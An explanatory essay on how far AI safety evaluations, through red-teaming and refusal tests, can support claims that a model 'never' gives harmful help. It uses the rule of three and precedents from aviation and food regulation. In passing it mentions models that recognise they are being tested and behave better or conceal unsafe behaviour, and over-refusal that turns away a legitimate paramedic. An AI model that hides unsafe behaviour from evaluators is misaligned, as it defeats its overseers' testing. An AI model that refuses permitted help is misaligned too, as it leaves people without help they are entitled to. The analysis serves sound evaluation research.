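# Stated AI safety targets and the failure rates that evaluations actually test

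## What is a safety target, and what does a test measure?

AI safety evaluation means testing an AI system for dangerous or unwanted behaviour, usually before its developer releases it. To test a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, testers typically write a set of harmful requests, send them to the model, and judge whether each reply is harmful. The developer compares the results with those of earlier models or with a level chosen in advance, and publishes them. Developers also state which outcomes must never happen or which risks must stay acceptable. These statements are often much stronger than anything the tests could establish. The difference also matters outside the companies, because regulators have begun to treat these tests as their main evidence, as Kaur (2026) observes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*.

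Most of the statements and results appear in two kinds of document. A safety framework is a company's published policy on the severe risks it tracks and what it will do about them. The first came out in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. A system card, which a developer publishes with a particular model, reports the model's safety tests and the developer's conclusions. Both now have counterparts in regulation. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, a framework is meant to ensure that the severe risks from a company's models "are acceptable". California's Senate Bill 53 requires a published framework and public reports on a model's capabilities, risk-assessment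 results and safeguards, according to *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, a client alert from the law firm Latham & Watkins.

Suppose a company announces that its chat assistant must never answer a certain kind of dangerous request, such as one for working instructions for a poison gas. Before release, its staff write 1,000 such requests and send each one once. The assistant refuses them all, and the company publicly reports no failures in 1,000 requests. The assistant then goes on sale, and users send it a million such requests every year.

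### From the target to the public claim

Five links connect the company's announcement to what the public comes to believe: a target, a tolerance, a test, a result and a claim.

A safety target is an outcome that a developer or author says must hold, such as "must never answer". Safety engineers in other industries also write targets in absolute terms. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites the aviation goal that "no single failure shall cause loss of life". *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) describes the mission of the whole field as ensuring that catastrophic failures never occur. Ziosi and colleagues note that some objectives are legally binding and others are aspirations. The wording of a target often doesn't make clear which kind it is.

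A risk tolerance is the greatest probability and severity of harm that someone is prepared to accept. These are the two components of risk in *Framing Risk* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST. Older industries also give the tolerance a unit. Ziosi and colleagues report that in American aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should be no more likely than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. None of these figures is zero, even though the "no single failure" goal also comes from aviation, which uses it as a target separate from its tolerance.

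Engineering alone cannot determine how much risk is tolerable. Drawing on long experience with critical systems such as flight control, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, treat tolerability as a social and political question about who bears the risk and who benefits. People seem to accept deaths on the road more readily than deaths in the air. NIST accordingly does not prescribe a risk tolerance and leaves organisations to define their own where no law or industry rule sets one.

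The developer of the chat assistant has a target but no stated tolerance. Its tolerance is zero if it means "never" literally. Otherwise, it would withdraw the product at some failure rate that nobody outside the company knows. Real companies are mostly in the same position. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks and found none that expressed a tolerance as probability combined with severity.

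Companies more often write down a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which their policy calls for stronger safeguards. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give a reason for this in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, arguing that a threshold stated directly in terms of risk is more principled but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommend that companies define risk thresholds first, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. The capability threshold then stands in for a risk tolerance the company has already defined. If a company skips the first step, an outsider cannot check whether its capability threshold is set at the right level.

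The test comes next, along with a decision threshold, which is the test result at which a stated decision changes. For example, the assistant's developer could have written, before testing, that more than two harmful replies in the thousand would delay the launch. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises making a risk threshold specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict on a model. When the rule is set also matters. The European code lets companies choose how much risk they accept, but they must choose beforehand and in measurable terms. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that this stops them from adjusting their tolerance when a launch is near.

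The test yields a measured failure rate, the share of trials in which the system failed. For the assistant this is zero in 1,000, but that describes only those trials. Judging its behaviour more generally requires the upper bound, which is the highest true failure rate still compatible with the test at a stated confidence, usually 95%. Kaur calculates that zero failures on 520 prompts, the size of one widely used benchmark, leaves an upper bound of 0.57%, or about one failure in 174. Such a test provides good evidence against a failure rate of one in a hundred but hardly any against one in a thousand. An upper bound therefore always includes both a rate and a level of confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby want every safety argument to include both how safe the system is and how confident anyone can be in that assessment. They interpret "95% confident" as expecting to be wrong one time in twenty.

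The public claim comes last. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish the measured claim, which the evidence directly supports, from the useful claim that people want to derive from it. In their software example, "We ran this standard test and discovered no errors" is a measured claim, and "the program has no unreachable code" is a useful one. To get from the first to the second, an engineer has to cite a theory of the test that explains why it would have exposed any unreachable code. For the chat assistant, the measured claim is that it refused 1,000 requests, and the useful claim is that it refuses requests of this kind.

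Kaur gives three conditions for inferring a system's behaviour in use from its behaviour in a test. The test needs enough trials to separate a real difference from noise. Its inputs have to represent those the system will receive in use. And the good behaviour has to extend beyond the particular prompts in the test, so that a pass shows more than that the system has learned to pass the test. The developer of the assistant has published a count, which helps with the first condition but not the other two.

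### Five ways in which target and test differ

Even if the staff are honest and the scoring is careful, the test can differ from the target in size, unit, proxy, conditions or decision rule.

The most obvious difference between a safety target and a test result is numerical. The target is zero failures, but a thousand trials without a failure can show only that the failure rate is probably under 0.3%. More trials lower that upper bound but never bring it to zero. How much this matters depends on the harm. Most people would accept a 0.3% bound on rude replies. Navaie remarks that a 99.9% success rate might count as excellent in most AI research, while in safety work the other 0.1% could include a catastrophe. On this view, a safety claim needs more evidence the more severe and irreversible the possible failures are.

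The unit can differ too. People care about harm per year, but the test counts failures per prompt. To convert one into the other, the developer needs to know how many dangerous requests arrive and how many of the harmful answers lead to actual harm. It can roughly count the requests after launch, but it may never learn how many answers lead to harm. The unit can change even within a single test, as Kaur shows with the published card for Claude 2, an early model from the AI company Anthropic. The card reports that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses among them. Readers can therefore calculate the failure rate per prompt but not per response, even though users receive individual responses.

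A proxy is something measured in place of the harm that matters, such as a score on a virology quiz in place of real help to someone building a weapon. Some of the assessments METR describes work roughly this way. Biologists help design questions, and evaluators compare the accuracy of the model's answers with that of experts. A good score is evidence of knowledge, but it doesn't establish whether a novice using the model could complete the laboratory work. Medical trials have the same problem when they measure, for instance, blood pressure instead of heart attacks. Kaur adopts the rule from medicine that such a substitute supports a claim about the real outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the population concerned. Capability thresholds are themselves proxies for risk. Ziosi and colleagues object that these thresholds mainly capture the possibility of harm and often neglect outside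 factors that also affect the level of risk, such as what threats exist.

The developer's staff sent each request once, but a persistent attacker who is refused will rephrase the request, split it into harmless-looking pieces, or try again later. An attack success rate, the share of deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave that succeed, therefore means little unless the tester says whether it counts single attempts or whole sets of them. If an expert sends a hundred probes and adjusts each in light of the last reply, Kaur counts them as one trial. Kaur also holds that a failure rate depends on how the testers attack, score the replies and draw the sample, as well as on the model, so changing any of these can change the rate even if the model stays the same. A model may also recognize that it is probably being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. If it behaves better because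 of this, a clean result is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

The fifth difference is in the decision rule, because the developer compares the result with rival models instead of its own tolerance. A claim of "fewer failures than the leading competitor" is easy to check and may be true. According to Ziosi and colleagues, older safety-critical industries check whether residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place, meets a fixed criterion. Many AI developers look instead at marginal risk, the difference from a baseline such as human performance, the company's previous model or a competitor's model. Stelling and colleagues found that several frameworks measure risk relative to competitors. European transport regulation sets a precedent for using a baseline, since it requires a new system to add no more risk than the existing state of the art. But the baseline in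 AI keeps moving, and if each company measures itself against the others, total risk can rise while each truthfully reports being no worse than its competitors.

Making a test bigger only helps when the problem is too small a sample. The developer of the assistant could test ten million requests, sending each one once, and still learn almost nothing about an attacker who keeps trying. Similarly, adding questions to a quiz does not make it a test of laboratory work.

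### When the gap misleads

A gap of any of these kinds is not in itself dishonest, because a target can express an aim. A hospital that says no surgeon shall operate on the wrong patient is not predicting that it will never happen. It would be odd, and perhaps worse, for the hospital to announce a target of one such operation in 50,000.

The test may also be the best one available. Navaie accepts that no finite set of tests can give comprehensive assurance about a general-purpose AI system, because its possible inputs and outputs are effectively unlimited. Bloomfield and Rushby add that nobody yet understands in detail how these models work, so evaluators rely on methods that treat the model as a closed box, such as random testing and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), and these give very low confidence. NIST warns that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive,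 since organisations cannot eliminate every failure and may waste scarce resources trying. A developer who waited for proof that a system would never fail would not release anything. That may be right for some systems, but the developer would have to justify it as a judgment about how much risk to tolerate.

A developer goes wrong by reporting a test result as if it established the target. For the invented assistant, the data support "We sent 1,000 requests and saw no failure" but not "Our testing confirms that the assistant never answers such requests". The case is harder when a company prints its target on one page and "we observed no harmful outputs" on the next. The second statement is accurate, but readers will take it to mean that the target was met. Kaur would have the company state the claim that its test supports instead of the bare observation. For the assistant, that means printing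 "under 0.3%, with 95% confidence, for requests sent once" beside the word "never".

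## What does zero tolerance mean once it has to be tested?

"Zero tolerance" can mean at least four things: an aim to work toward without promising to reach it; a rule that anyone who detects a failure, however small, must act on it; a report that a test found no failures; or a guarantee that failures do not occur.

The chat assistant that refused all 1,000 dangerous requests might still, a month after launch, give one user working instructions for a poison gas. The company could keep zero failures as an aim, since nobody claimed to have reached it. It would break a zero-tolerance rule unless it did whatever it had said it would do, such as withdrawing the product. The count of zero failures in testing would still be true, because it covers only those 1,000 requests. A guarantee of zero failures would be false after that single reply. A company that has said only "zero tolerance for weapons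 assistance" can claim afterwards that it meant whichever of these the failure did not contradict.

Regulators in older fields have had to be more specific, because inspectors and engineers needed to know what to do.

### Listeria in 25 grams

Listeria monocytogenes is a bacterium that can cause fatal food poisoning. US regulators have a zero-tolerance policy for it in certain foods, which means that it must not be detected in any 25-gram sample, as Lijana explains in *Listeria-related Regulations, FDA & USDA*. The US Department of Agriculture's inspection service, FSIS, applies the policy to ready-to-eat meat such as sliced ham by treating a whole lot as adulterated if a laboratory detects any level of the bacterium in the product or on a surface the product has passed over.

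The instructions specify much that the word "zero" leaves open. Inspectors collect one pound of product, down from two pounds before a revision of the directive. They should preferably wait until three hours into production, to give bacteria inside the machinery time to come out. The sample represents a production lot, which is generally everything the plant makes between one full cleaning and the next. A plant may shorten its run from eight hours to four on the day of a test so that it has less meat to hold back, but it may not reduce the lot to a single one-pound piece. After a positive result, the investigation can extend to other lots that share ingredients or a faulty cooking step.

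Zero tolerance here means that a laboratory finds no Listeria in 25 grams, about an eighteenth of the pound that the inspector collects. Lijana notes that other countries allow up to 100 bacteria (measured as colony-forming units) per gram in some foods, or 2,500 in a 25-gram sample. The American limit is far stricter, but it is still a limit on what a laboratory finds in a sample, so regulators can enforce it without believing that ham never carries Listeria. FSIS has used the share of samples that test positive to revise where its inspectors look. The rule also doesn't prevent every failure. The trade magazine Food Safety describes a fatal outbreak across several states, linked to Boar's Head deli meats, that exposed gaps in the agency's oversight.

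### The Delaney Clause and better chemistry

In 1958 Congress set a stricter zero-tolerance rule for food additives. Under the Delaney Clause, no additive counts as safe if it causes cancer in people or animals. According to the federal appeals court ruling in *Les v. Reilly* (9th Cir. 1992), scientists told Congress that they could not determine a safe dose of a carcinogen, so they wanted to prohibit all carcinogens. The rule was adopted because the safe dose was unknown, although nobody had shown that every dose was dangerous.

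Farmers also gave animals cancer-causing drugs that mostly left the body before slaughter. Congress made an exception for these drugs in 1962, provided that government-approved tests found "no residue" in the meat. The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel examined this exception in *The Food and Drug Administration's Discretion to Approve Methods of Detection* (1995) and pointed out that a negative result on an approved test does not prove the meat is free of residue. Representative Leonor Sullivan had raised this problem in Congress in 1962, citing hormone-treated chickens that the government had considered safe until someone found residues in the skin. Removing the chickens from the market cost $10 million. Sullivan's amendment to delete the exception failed.

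As chemists learned to detect smaller traces, "no residue" became a stricter standard. Meat that passed one test could fail the next without any change in the meat. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to give the term a fixed meaning based on risk. It estimated the concentration that would cause no significant increase in cancer, adjusted it for how much of each food people eat, and treated anything below the resulting level as "no residue".

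The Justice Department's lawyers rejected that definition. They concluded that if an approved test detects a residue, the residue exists, however harmless it may be. But they also let the FDA choose the test. The agency could refuse a test too crude to detect a significant risk, and it did not have to adopt a more sensitive one whenever chemists invented it. FDA (2002) changed the regulations so that "no residue" meant nothing detectable by the approved method, which left the agency's choice of method to determine how much residue it tolerated.

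That arrangement depends on a working test. The FDA's *Phibro Animal Health Corp.; Carbadox in Medicated Swine Feed* revoked the approved test for carbadox, a carcinogenic drug for pigs, in 2023. The test had used a single breakdown product as a proxy for all the dangerous residues. Two years later, according to Food Safety, the drug was still on the market with no approved test.

For additives outside the exception, the courts enforced the ban even when the risk was negligible. In 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency found that four pesticides caused cancer but kept permitting them in processed food because the risk was so small. The Ninth Circuit overruled it. The agency reasonably objected that the law could ban a pesticide that became concentrated during processing while allowing a more dangerous one that did not, but the judges replied that only Congress could change this. Congress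 did so for pesticides in 1996, though other additives stayed under the "zero-risk" standard, as the Congressional Research Service's *Pesticide Legislation* stresses. In January 2025 the FDA applied that standard to revoke the authorization of Red No. 3, a food dye that had caused cancer in male rats, while acknowledging in the same notice that the mechanism does not occur in humans (FDA, 2025).

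### Aviation's one in a billion

Aviation regulators come closest to asking for a guarantee. US rules require any catastrophic failure condition, meaning one that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, to be "extremely improbable". The Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for aircraft makers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), defines this as a failure that nobody expects during the entire operating life of all aircraft of that type. The one-in-a-billion tolerance is the numerical version of this definition.

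The guidance also explains where the number came from. In the 1960s the British authority responsible for certifying Concorde took severe accidents to happen about once in a million flight hours. It attributed roughly a tenth of them to the aircraft's systems, which gave a ceiling of one in ten million for all such failures together. Adding up every hazard on an aircraft proved impractical. The authority therefore assumed that there were at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

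10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

Every factor in that line is a rough estimate or an assumption. The result applies to a single failure condition, so an aircraft with a hundred such conditions could meet it for each one and have a combined risk a hundred times higher. The FAA states that its values are not accident-rate goals or expectations. It keeps them because aircraft designed using them have had an acceptable record in service.

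Engineers calculate a failure rate of one in a billion flight hours from the observed failure rates of components, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flight. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. This calculation is wrong if the systems are not independent, for instance because a fire in one compartment would destroy both, so analysts have to look for shared causes. The FAA also does not rely on the calculation alone. As a rule, no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely it is, and a calculated rate of one in a billion does not suffice if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The agency does not consider it feasible to quantify flight crew errors, which is a reason for caution when someone proposes a comparable number for an AI system that talks to millions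 of people.

### Navaie's argument for zero

Navaie borrows aviation's figure as an analogy for AI safety and declines to use it as a target. The argument for zero runs roughly as follows:

1. Most AI research demonstrates what a system can do. Safety research has to demonstrate what a system will not do, even when someone pushes it.
2. The possible losses are fat-tailed, meaning that rare, extreme outcomes account for much of the risk. Good average performance therefore says little about safety.
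3. Some of these losses would be irreversible, and nobody can ethically cause one to find out how often it happens.
4. Advanced models may conceal unsafe behaviour during a test, which weakens the evidence from a pass.
5. The worse and less reversible the possible failures, the stronger the evidence for safety has to be.

Navaie concludes that any non-zero rate of catastrophic failure is "presumptively unacceptable until exhaustive analysis shows otherwise". But Navaie says nobody can calculate a specific acceptable rate for AI alignment, the problem of making capable systems pursue aims compatible with human values. There are no long-run accident statistics, the systems keep changing, and nobody can list all the ways they might fail.

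The first four premises make a good case against treating an ordinary benchmark score as proof of safety, but zero tolerance is harder to justify. The fifth premise supports a tolerance that shrinks as the harm grows, without reaching zero. Aviation already has such a tolerance, on the order of one in 100,000 per flight hour for a failure that causes physical distress and possibly injuries, and one in a billion for a catastrophe. Zero tolerance would need a further premise, perhaps that no benefit could justify even the smallest probability of catastrophe, a premise that would forbid a great deal besides AI.

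If Navaie uses "presumptively" to assign a burden of proof, the position is consistent, since a developer can be required to show that a system is safe even if nobody has named an acceptable failure rate. But that burden is hard to meet, because nobody can exhaustively analyse a system with effectively unlimited inputs. Under another version of the principle in the same work, researchers should analyse the failure probability exhaustively and reduce it. Someone then has to choose how far to reduce it, and any level above zero is a tolerance.

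A quantified guarantee would help, but AI researchers do not have one. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe the danger from AI agents that surpass humans as extremely severe and of unknown likelihood. They cite surveys in which many machine-learning researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%, but these are opinions rather than estimates based on an accident record like Concorde's. They apply the precautionary principle, which calls for assessing such risks carefully before taking them and avoiding experiments that could end in catastrophe. They also propose a research programme to build a "Scientist AI", a system without goals of its own that would estimate the probability of harm from another system's planned action and block the action if the probability was too high. The probabilities would come from this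 future research. They recognize that even then, the decision to block would depend on people's risk tolerances.

### The costs of insisting on zero

Testing cannot guarantee a failure rate of zero, because the upper bound on the rate stays above zero no matter how many trials are clean. This doesn't undermine a rule like the one for Listeria, which was never a claim about untested ham.

A different objection does apply to rules, which is that eliminating one harm can cause others. An assistant that refuses every request will never help build a weapon. One that refuses anything mentioning nerve agents may come close, but it will also turn away a paramedic who needs to treat someone exposed to one. If the developer counts only harmful answers, that refusal will not appear in the results. Red No. 3 shows how far such a rule can go once the law forbids weighing anything else. The economist Rune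 Elvik made a related criticism of Sweden's road-safety policy in 1999, arguing that eliminating one cause of death could use up money that would have prevented more deaths elsewhere. He relied on a shaky conversion of lost income into lost lives, but the concern about competing uses of money does not depend on it. A defender of zero tolerance can reply that preventing one mass killing is worth a great many unhelpful refusals. That may well be right, but it is still a trade-off, because it tolerates those refusals.

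A stated tolerance of zero can also hide the tolerance actually in use. The food regulators at least publish the sample size or the approved method. Suppose one AI company releases its model after 1,000 clean trials and another after 100. Both can announce zero tolerance, although the second has accepted roughly ten times as much uncertainty about the failure rate. A better way to trick the model can also raise the measured failure rate from zero to ten per cent, just as a better assay once found the hormone in the chickens.

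If a single failure stops a launch, the company also has an incentive to test less, because every additional test is another chance to fail. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker has warned that "zero" targets in industry encourage people to suppress reports and manipulate accident figures. An AI company can similarly keep failures off its record, without falsifying anything, by ending its tests sooner.

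### Whether an unreachable goal can be rational

These objections still allow zero as an aim, which philosophers have debated in the case of Vision Zero, the long-term goal Sweden adopted in 1997 that road traffic should not kill or seriously injure anyone. Rosencrantz, Edvardsson and Hansson report in *Vision Zero* (2007) that the most common criticism is that the goal is irrational. Edvardsson Björnberg explains in *Utopian Goals* (2008) that these critics think a goal nobody can achieve is no use for choosing the means to achieve it. Other critics add that people stop trying once they realize they will always fall short.

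Edvardsson and Hansson (2005), in *When is a goal rational?*, judge a goal by whether having it helps people get closer to what they want. They look for four properties, each of which a goal can have to a greater or lesser degree:

- precision, so that people know what they are aiming at;
- evaluability, so that they can tell how far they have come;
- approachability, so that effort can bring them nearer;
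- motivity, so that the goal makes them want to act.

A goal does not have to be fully attainable to be rational. Rosencrantz and colleagues observe that political movements have pursued freedom and justice for centuries without fully achieving them, and it would be strange to call those goals irrational.

Vision Zero also shows that an unreachable goal can guide a choice of means. Replacing traffic lights with roundabouts tends to produce more crashes, but at lower speeds, so fewer people die. A planner trying to eliminate deaths and serious injuries would therefore build the roundabout, while one trying to minimize crashes would keep the lights. The goal was vague in places, notably about when it should be achieved, so Sweden added an interim target of 220 deaths by 2020. It recorded 223 in 2019.

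The goal "The model never helps build a weapon" does reasonably well by the same criteria. It is clear which direction is better, developers can make a model harder to misuse, and the goal may motivate them. Its weak point is evaluability. Sweden can count its road deaths, but an AI developer mainly sees the failures that its own tests provoke, and anyone who did get help with a weapon has good reason to hide it. The developer could still set an interim target for something it can measure, such as the success rate of a specified kind of attack by a specified date. Sweden's published target of 220 deaths let anyone check whether the country had missed it, without implying that 220 deaths were acceptable.

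## How low a failure rate can a test show?

The chat assistant that refused all 1,000 dangerous requests has a measured failure rate of zero, but its true failure rate, p, may be higher. The assistant handles one request safely with probability 1 − p, and n independent requests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean run of 1,000 would practically never happen if p were one in ten, so the test rules out that rate. The result is no evidence against a rate of one in a million, because almost every such test would come out clean at that rate too. The upper bound on p is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time.

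### The rule of three

To find that rate, solve

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So

p ≈ 3/n.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand published this "rule of three" in 1983, in a medical paper about what doctors can conclude when nothing has gone wrong. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues applied it to keyhole surgery in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), when surgeons were reporting series of operations without a death. In the published series they checked, no patient had died or lost a limb because of a major injury to a blood vessel. The rule gave upper bounds on the rate of these outcomes of 4 to 120 per 1,000 operations, depending on the study.

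For the assistant, n is 1,000 and the upper bound is 0.3%. Users send it a million dangerous requests a year, so the test result is compatible with up to about 3,000 dangerous answers a year. This is a worst case and not a forecast. The true number might be 30 or zero, and we could hardly distinguish those two from the test result.

Each tenfold reduction in the rate takes ten times as many clean trials:

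| Failure rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% takes far fewer extra requests than substantially lowering the bound. For 99% confidence, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.6, so the same 1,000 requests give a bound of 0.46%. A 95% confidence level means that if the true rate were above the bound, fewer than one test in twenty would find no failures. At 99%, fewer than one in a hundred would. The confidence level isn't the probability that the true rate is below the bound, which also depends on what one had reason to believe before testing.

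Statistical software often reports a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each end. With no failures, the interval starts at zero and the true rate can't be lower, so the interval actually has 97.5% confidence, as GraphPad's *The meaning of "95% confidence" when the numerator is zero* explains. For the assistant, it would end at 0.37%.

How much a test with no failures tells us depends on which failure rates we are trying to tell apart. Kaur calculates that, on a test of 520 prompts, a model that fails on 0.5% of prompts is about 14 times as likely to show no failures as one that fails on 1%, so a result with no failures is good evidence for the lower rate. But a model that fails on 0.05% of prompts is only 1.3 times as likely to show no failures as one that fails on 0.1%. Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are large enough for common harms but several orders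 of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

### When some trials fail

If the test finds failures, the exact binomial method gives the upper bound. For k failures, the bound is the value of p at which the chance of seeing k or fewer would be 5%. With k = 0, this is the equation above. One failure in 1,000 gives an upper bound of about 0.47%, and two give about 0.63%.

Suppose the developer had decided in advance to delay the launch if the test produced more than two harmful replies in the thousand. With exactly two, the launch would go ahead, even though that result is compatible with about 6,300 harmful replies a year. An assistant with a true failure rate of five in a thousand would pass this test about one time in eight. The rule is therefore less strict than a 0.2% cap on the true failure rate.

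*PresenceBench* (2026) tests how language models adapt to a user's state. Human raters found 13 safety failures in 360 cases, a rate of 3.6%, with an exact 95% interval from 1.9% to 6.1%. The failures were concentrated in one model, DeepSeek, so the pooled rate may not describe any of the tested models well. In the same data, an experimental setup failed in 6 of 72 cases and the plain version in 1 of 72. The interval for the difference runs from −0.6 to +15.7 percentage points, so it is unclear which version is safer.

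A test can suggest a low failure rate even if the model fails once. Kaur notes that at a true rate of 1%, 520 prompts should produce about five failures, so finding only one suggests that the rate is lower.

### Templates, graders and rounding

The 0.3% bound assumes that the thousand requests are independent draws from the requests that matter. Test writers rarely choose requests that way. They might write 20 templates, such as a fictional story or a question from a supposed chemist, and fill each with 50 different substances. If the assistant recognizes the harmful request in a story about one poison, it will probably recognize it in the same story about another.

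A standard correction from survey statistics divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between the results of two prompts from the same template. With m = 50 and ρ = 0.2, the divisor is 10.8. The thousand prompts then give as much information as about 93 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.3% to about 3.2%, or 32,000 dangerous answers a year.

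Writing more prompts from the same templates hardly helps. With ρ at 0.2, 20 templates can never be equivalent to more than 100 independent prompts, however many prompts each one produces. Spreading the same thousand prompts over 200 templates, with five prompts each, would make them equivalent to about 556 independent prompts, for a bound of 0.54%. The developer would need other data to estimate the correlation, such as results from an older model that fails more often, because a test in which every trial has the same result contains no information about it.

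The grader, whether a person or another AI model, also makes mistakes. If it catches only 80% of harmful replies, the 0.3% bound applies to the failures the grader would catch, and the bound on all failures is 0.3% ÷ 0.8, or 0.375%. This correction is much smaller than the one for templates. Correcting for both raises the bound to about 4%.

The 80% is an estimate too. If it comes from a test in which the grader caught 16 of 20 known failures, the true share could be anywhere from 56% to 94%. Dividing by 0.8 also assumes that the grader misses failures roughly at random. A grader that does not recognize a correct synthesis route written in chemical shorthand will miss every failure of that kind, and running more trials will not reveal them.

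Rounding can also hide failures. Four failures in 1,000 trials is a rate of 0.4%, which appears as 0% in a table without decimals. The upper bound for four failures is about 0.9%, three times the bound for zero failures. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a published 0% does not establish that there were no failures unless the developer also gives the number of trials or the rounding rule.

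The bound also depends on the developer choosing the test before seeing the results. If the assistant's true failure rate is 0.3%, a single test of 1,000 requests has a 5% chance of showing no failures. If the developer runs ten such tests and publishes the best one, the chance that at least one shows no failures is about 40%. A similar problem arises when engineers retrain the model on the prompts it failed and then rerun the same 1,000, because a result with no failures then shows mainly that the retraining worked on those prompts.

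### A million years of testing

Engineers of flight-control software faced the same problem decades before chatbots were tested. The calculations behind aviation's one-in-a-billion figure work for parts that wear out, but software fails because of design mistakes, which every copy shares. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* therefore considers what it would take to measure the failure rate by testing.

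A system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour mission would, at that limit, run for an average of ten billion hours, or more than 1.1 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the expected wait for the first failure to 114 years, but one failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

Some engineers hoped to shorten testing by fixing each bug as it appeared and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six programs. In one of them, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, reaching the required level would mean removing 23 bugs, and the last would take about 340,000 years of testing to find.

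Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why testing and fixing software brings diminishing returns. Bugs that cause frequent failures surface first, leaving those that rarely cause one. In one set of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to check seems to be another long run without failures.

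They also say that someone who starts with no relevant knowledge and sees a system run for some time without failure should give it a 50% chance of running that long again without failure. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the testers would need to have already seen a billion failure-free hours. If the same rule is applied to requests instead of hours, the assistant has an even chance of refusing all of the next 1,000 dangerous requests, and about one chance in 1,000 of refusing all of the year's million.

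These results do not apply directly to AI models, because many AI tests are fast. Butler and Finelli made an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested quickly. If a system received one input a month and each took a tenth of a second to test, 16 days of testing would be enough. They set this case aside because a flight-control system handles at least ten inputs a second. A chat assistant is closer to the exception. A company can run thousands of short conversations in parallel, so it could run three million trials.

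Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, returned to the question and found that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. Confidence was now limited by how far testers could trust the test equipment and the "oracle", which decides whether an output is correct. For the assistant, the oracle is the grader. Nobody will read three million replies by hand, and three million independent, realistic requests for a poison-gas recipe seem hard to find. Littlewood and Strigini also rejected the idea, which others had attributed to them, that one numerical limit applies to all software. What testers can show depends on the system and the evidence available about it.

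### What earlier evidence can add

Testers usually have some evidence about a product before they test it, such as the company's record with similar products, but Littlewood and Strigini (1993) found that a short record supports little confidence. If a development method has succeeded on all n previous projects, and one knew nothing about it beforehand, the expected chance that it will succeed again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, that is 11/12, which leaves a 1 in 12 chance that the next product will miss its target. The calculation also assumes that the next project resembles the earlier ones.

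Redundancy can also support a claim of a low failure rate. If a model and a separate filter each miss one dangerous request in 1,000, together they would let through one in a million, but only if they fail independently. The same condition applies to paired systems on an aircraft. In experiments where separate teams wrote programs for the same task, combining the programs helped much less than it would have if their failures had been independent. Some inputs are harder than others, so an input that causes one program to fail is more likely to cause another to fail.

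A statistical method developed partly at City, University of London, shows how much such evidence could be worth if it could be quantified. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe.

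Zhao and colleagues then suppose that the engineers have some confidence, before any road testing, that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver. Many sets of beliefs fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the most pessimistic answer. If the engineers start out 90% confident, they need 69 million fatality-free miles. If they start out only 10% confident, they need 476 million, which is more than the rule of three requires.

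The same formula works for the assistant. If a developer was 90% confident before the test that the assistant fails on at most one in a million dangerous requests, they could conclude from the 1,000 clean trials that its failure rate is below 0.075%. With 10% confidence beforehand, they could conclude only that the rate is below about 0.5%.

The favourable case depends mostly on the engineers' confidence before the test begins. The 69 million miles raise confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver from 90% to 95%. No amount of clean driving can support a claim of a lower failure rate than the one the engineers started with, because their prior beliefs give no reason to trust a lower one. They therefore need a justification for the initial 90%. For cars, Zhao and colleagues point to simple backup systems that bring the vehicle to a safe stop and that engineers can verify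 by conventional means. It is harder to name anything comparable inside a language model.

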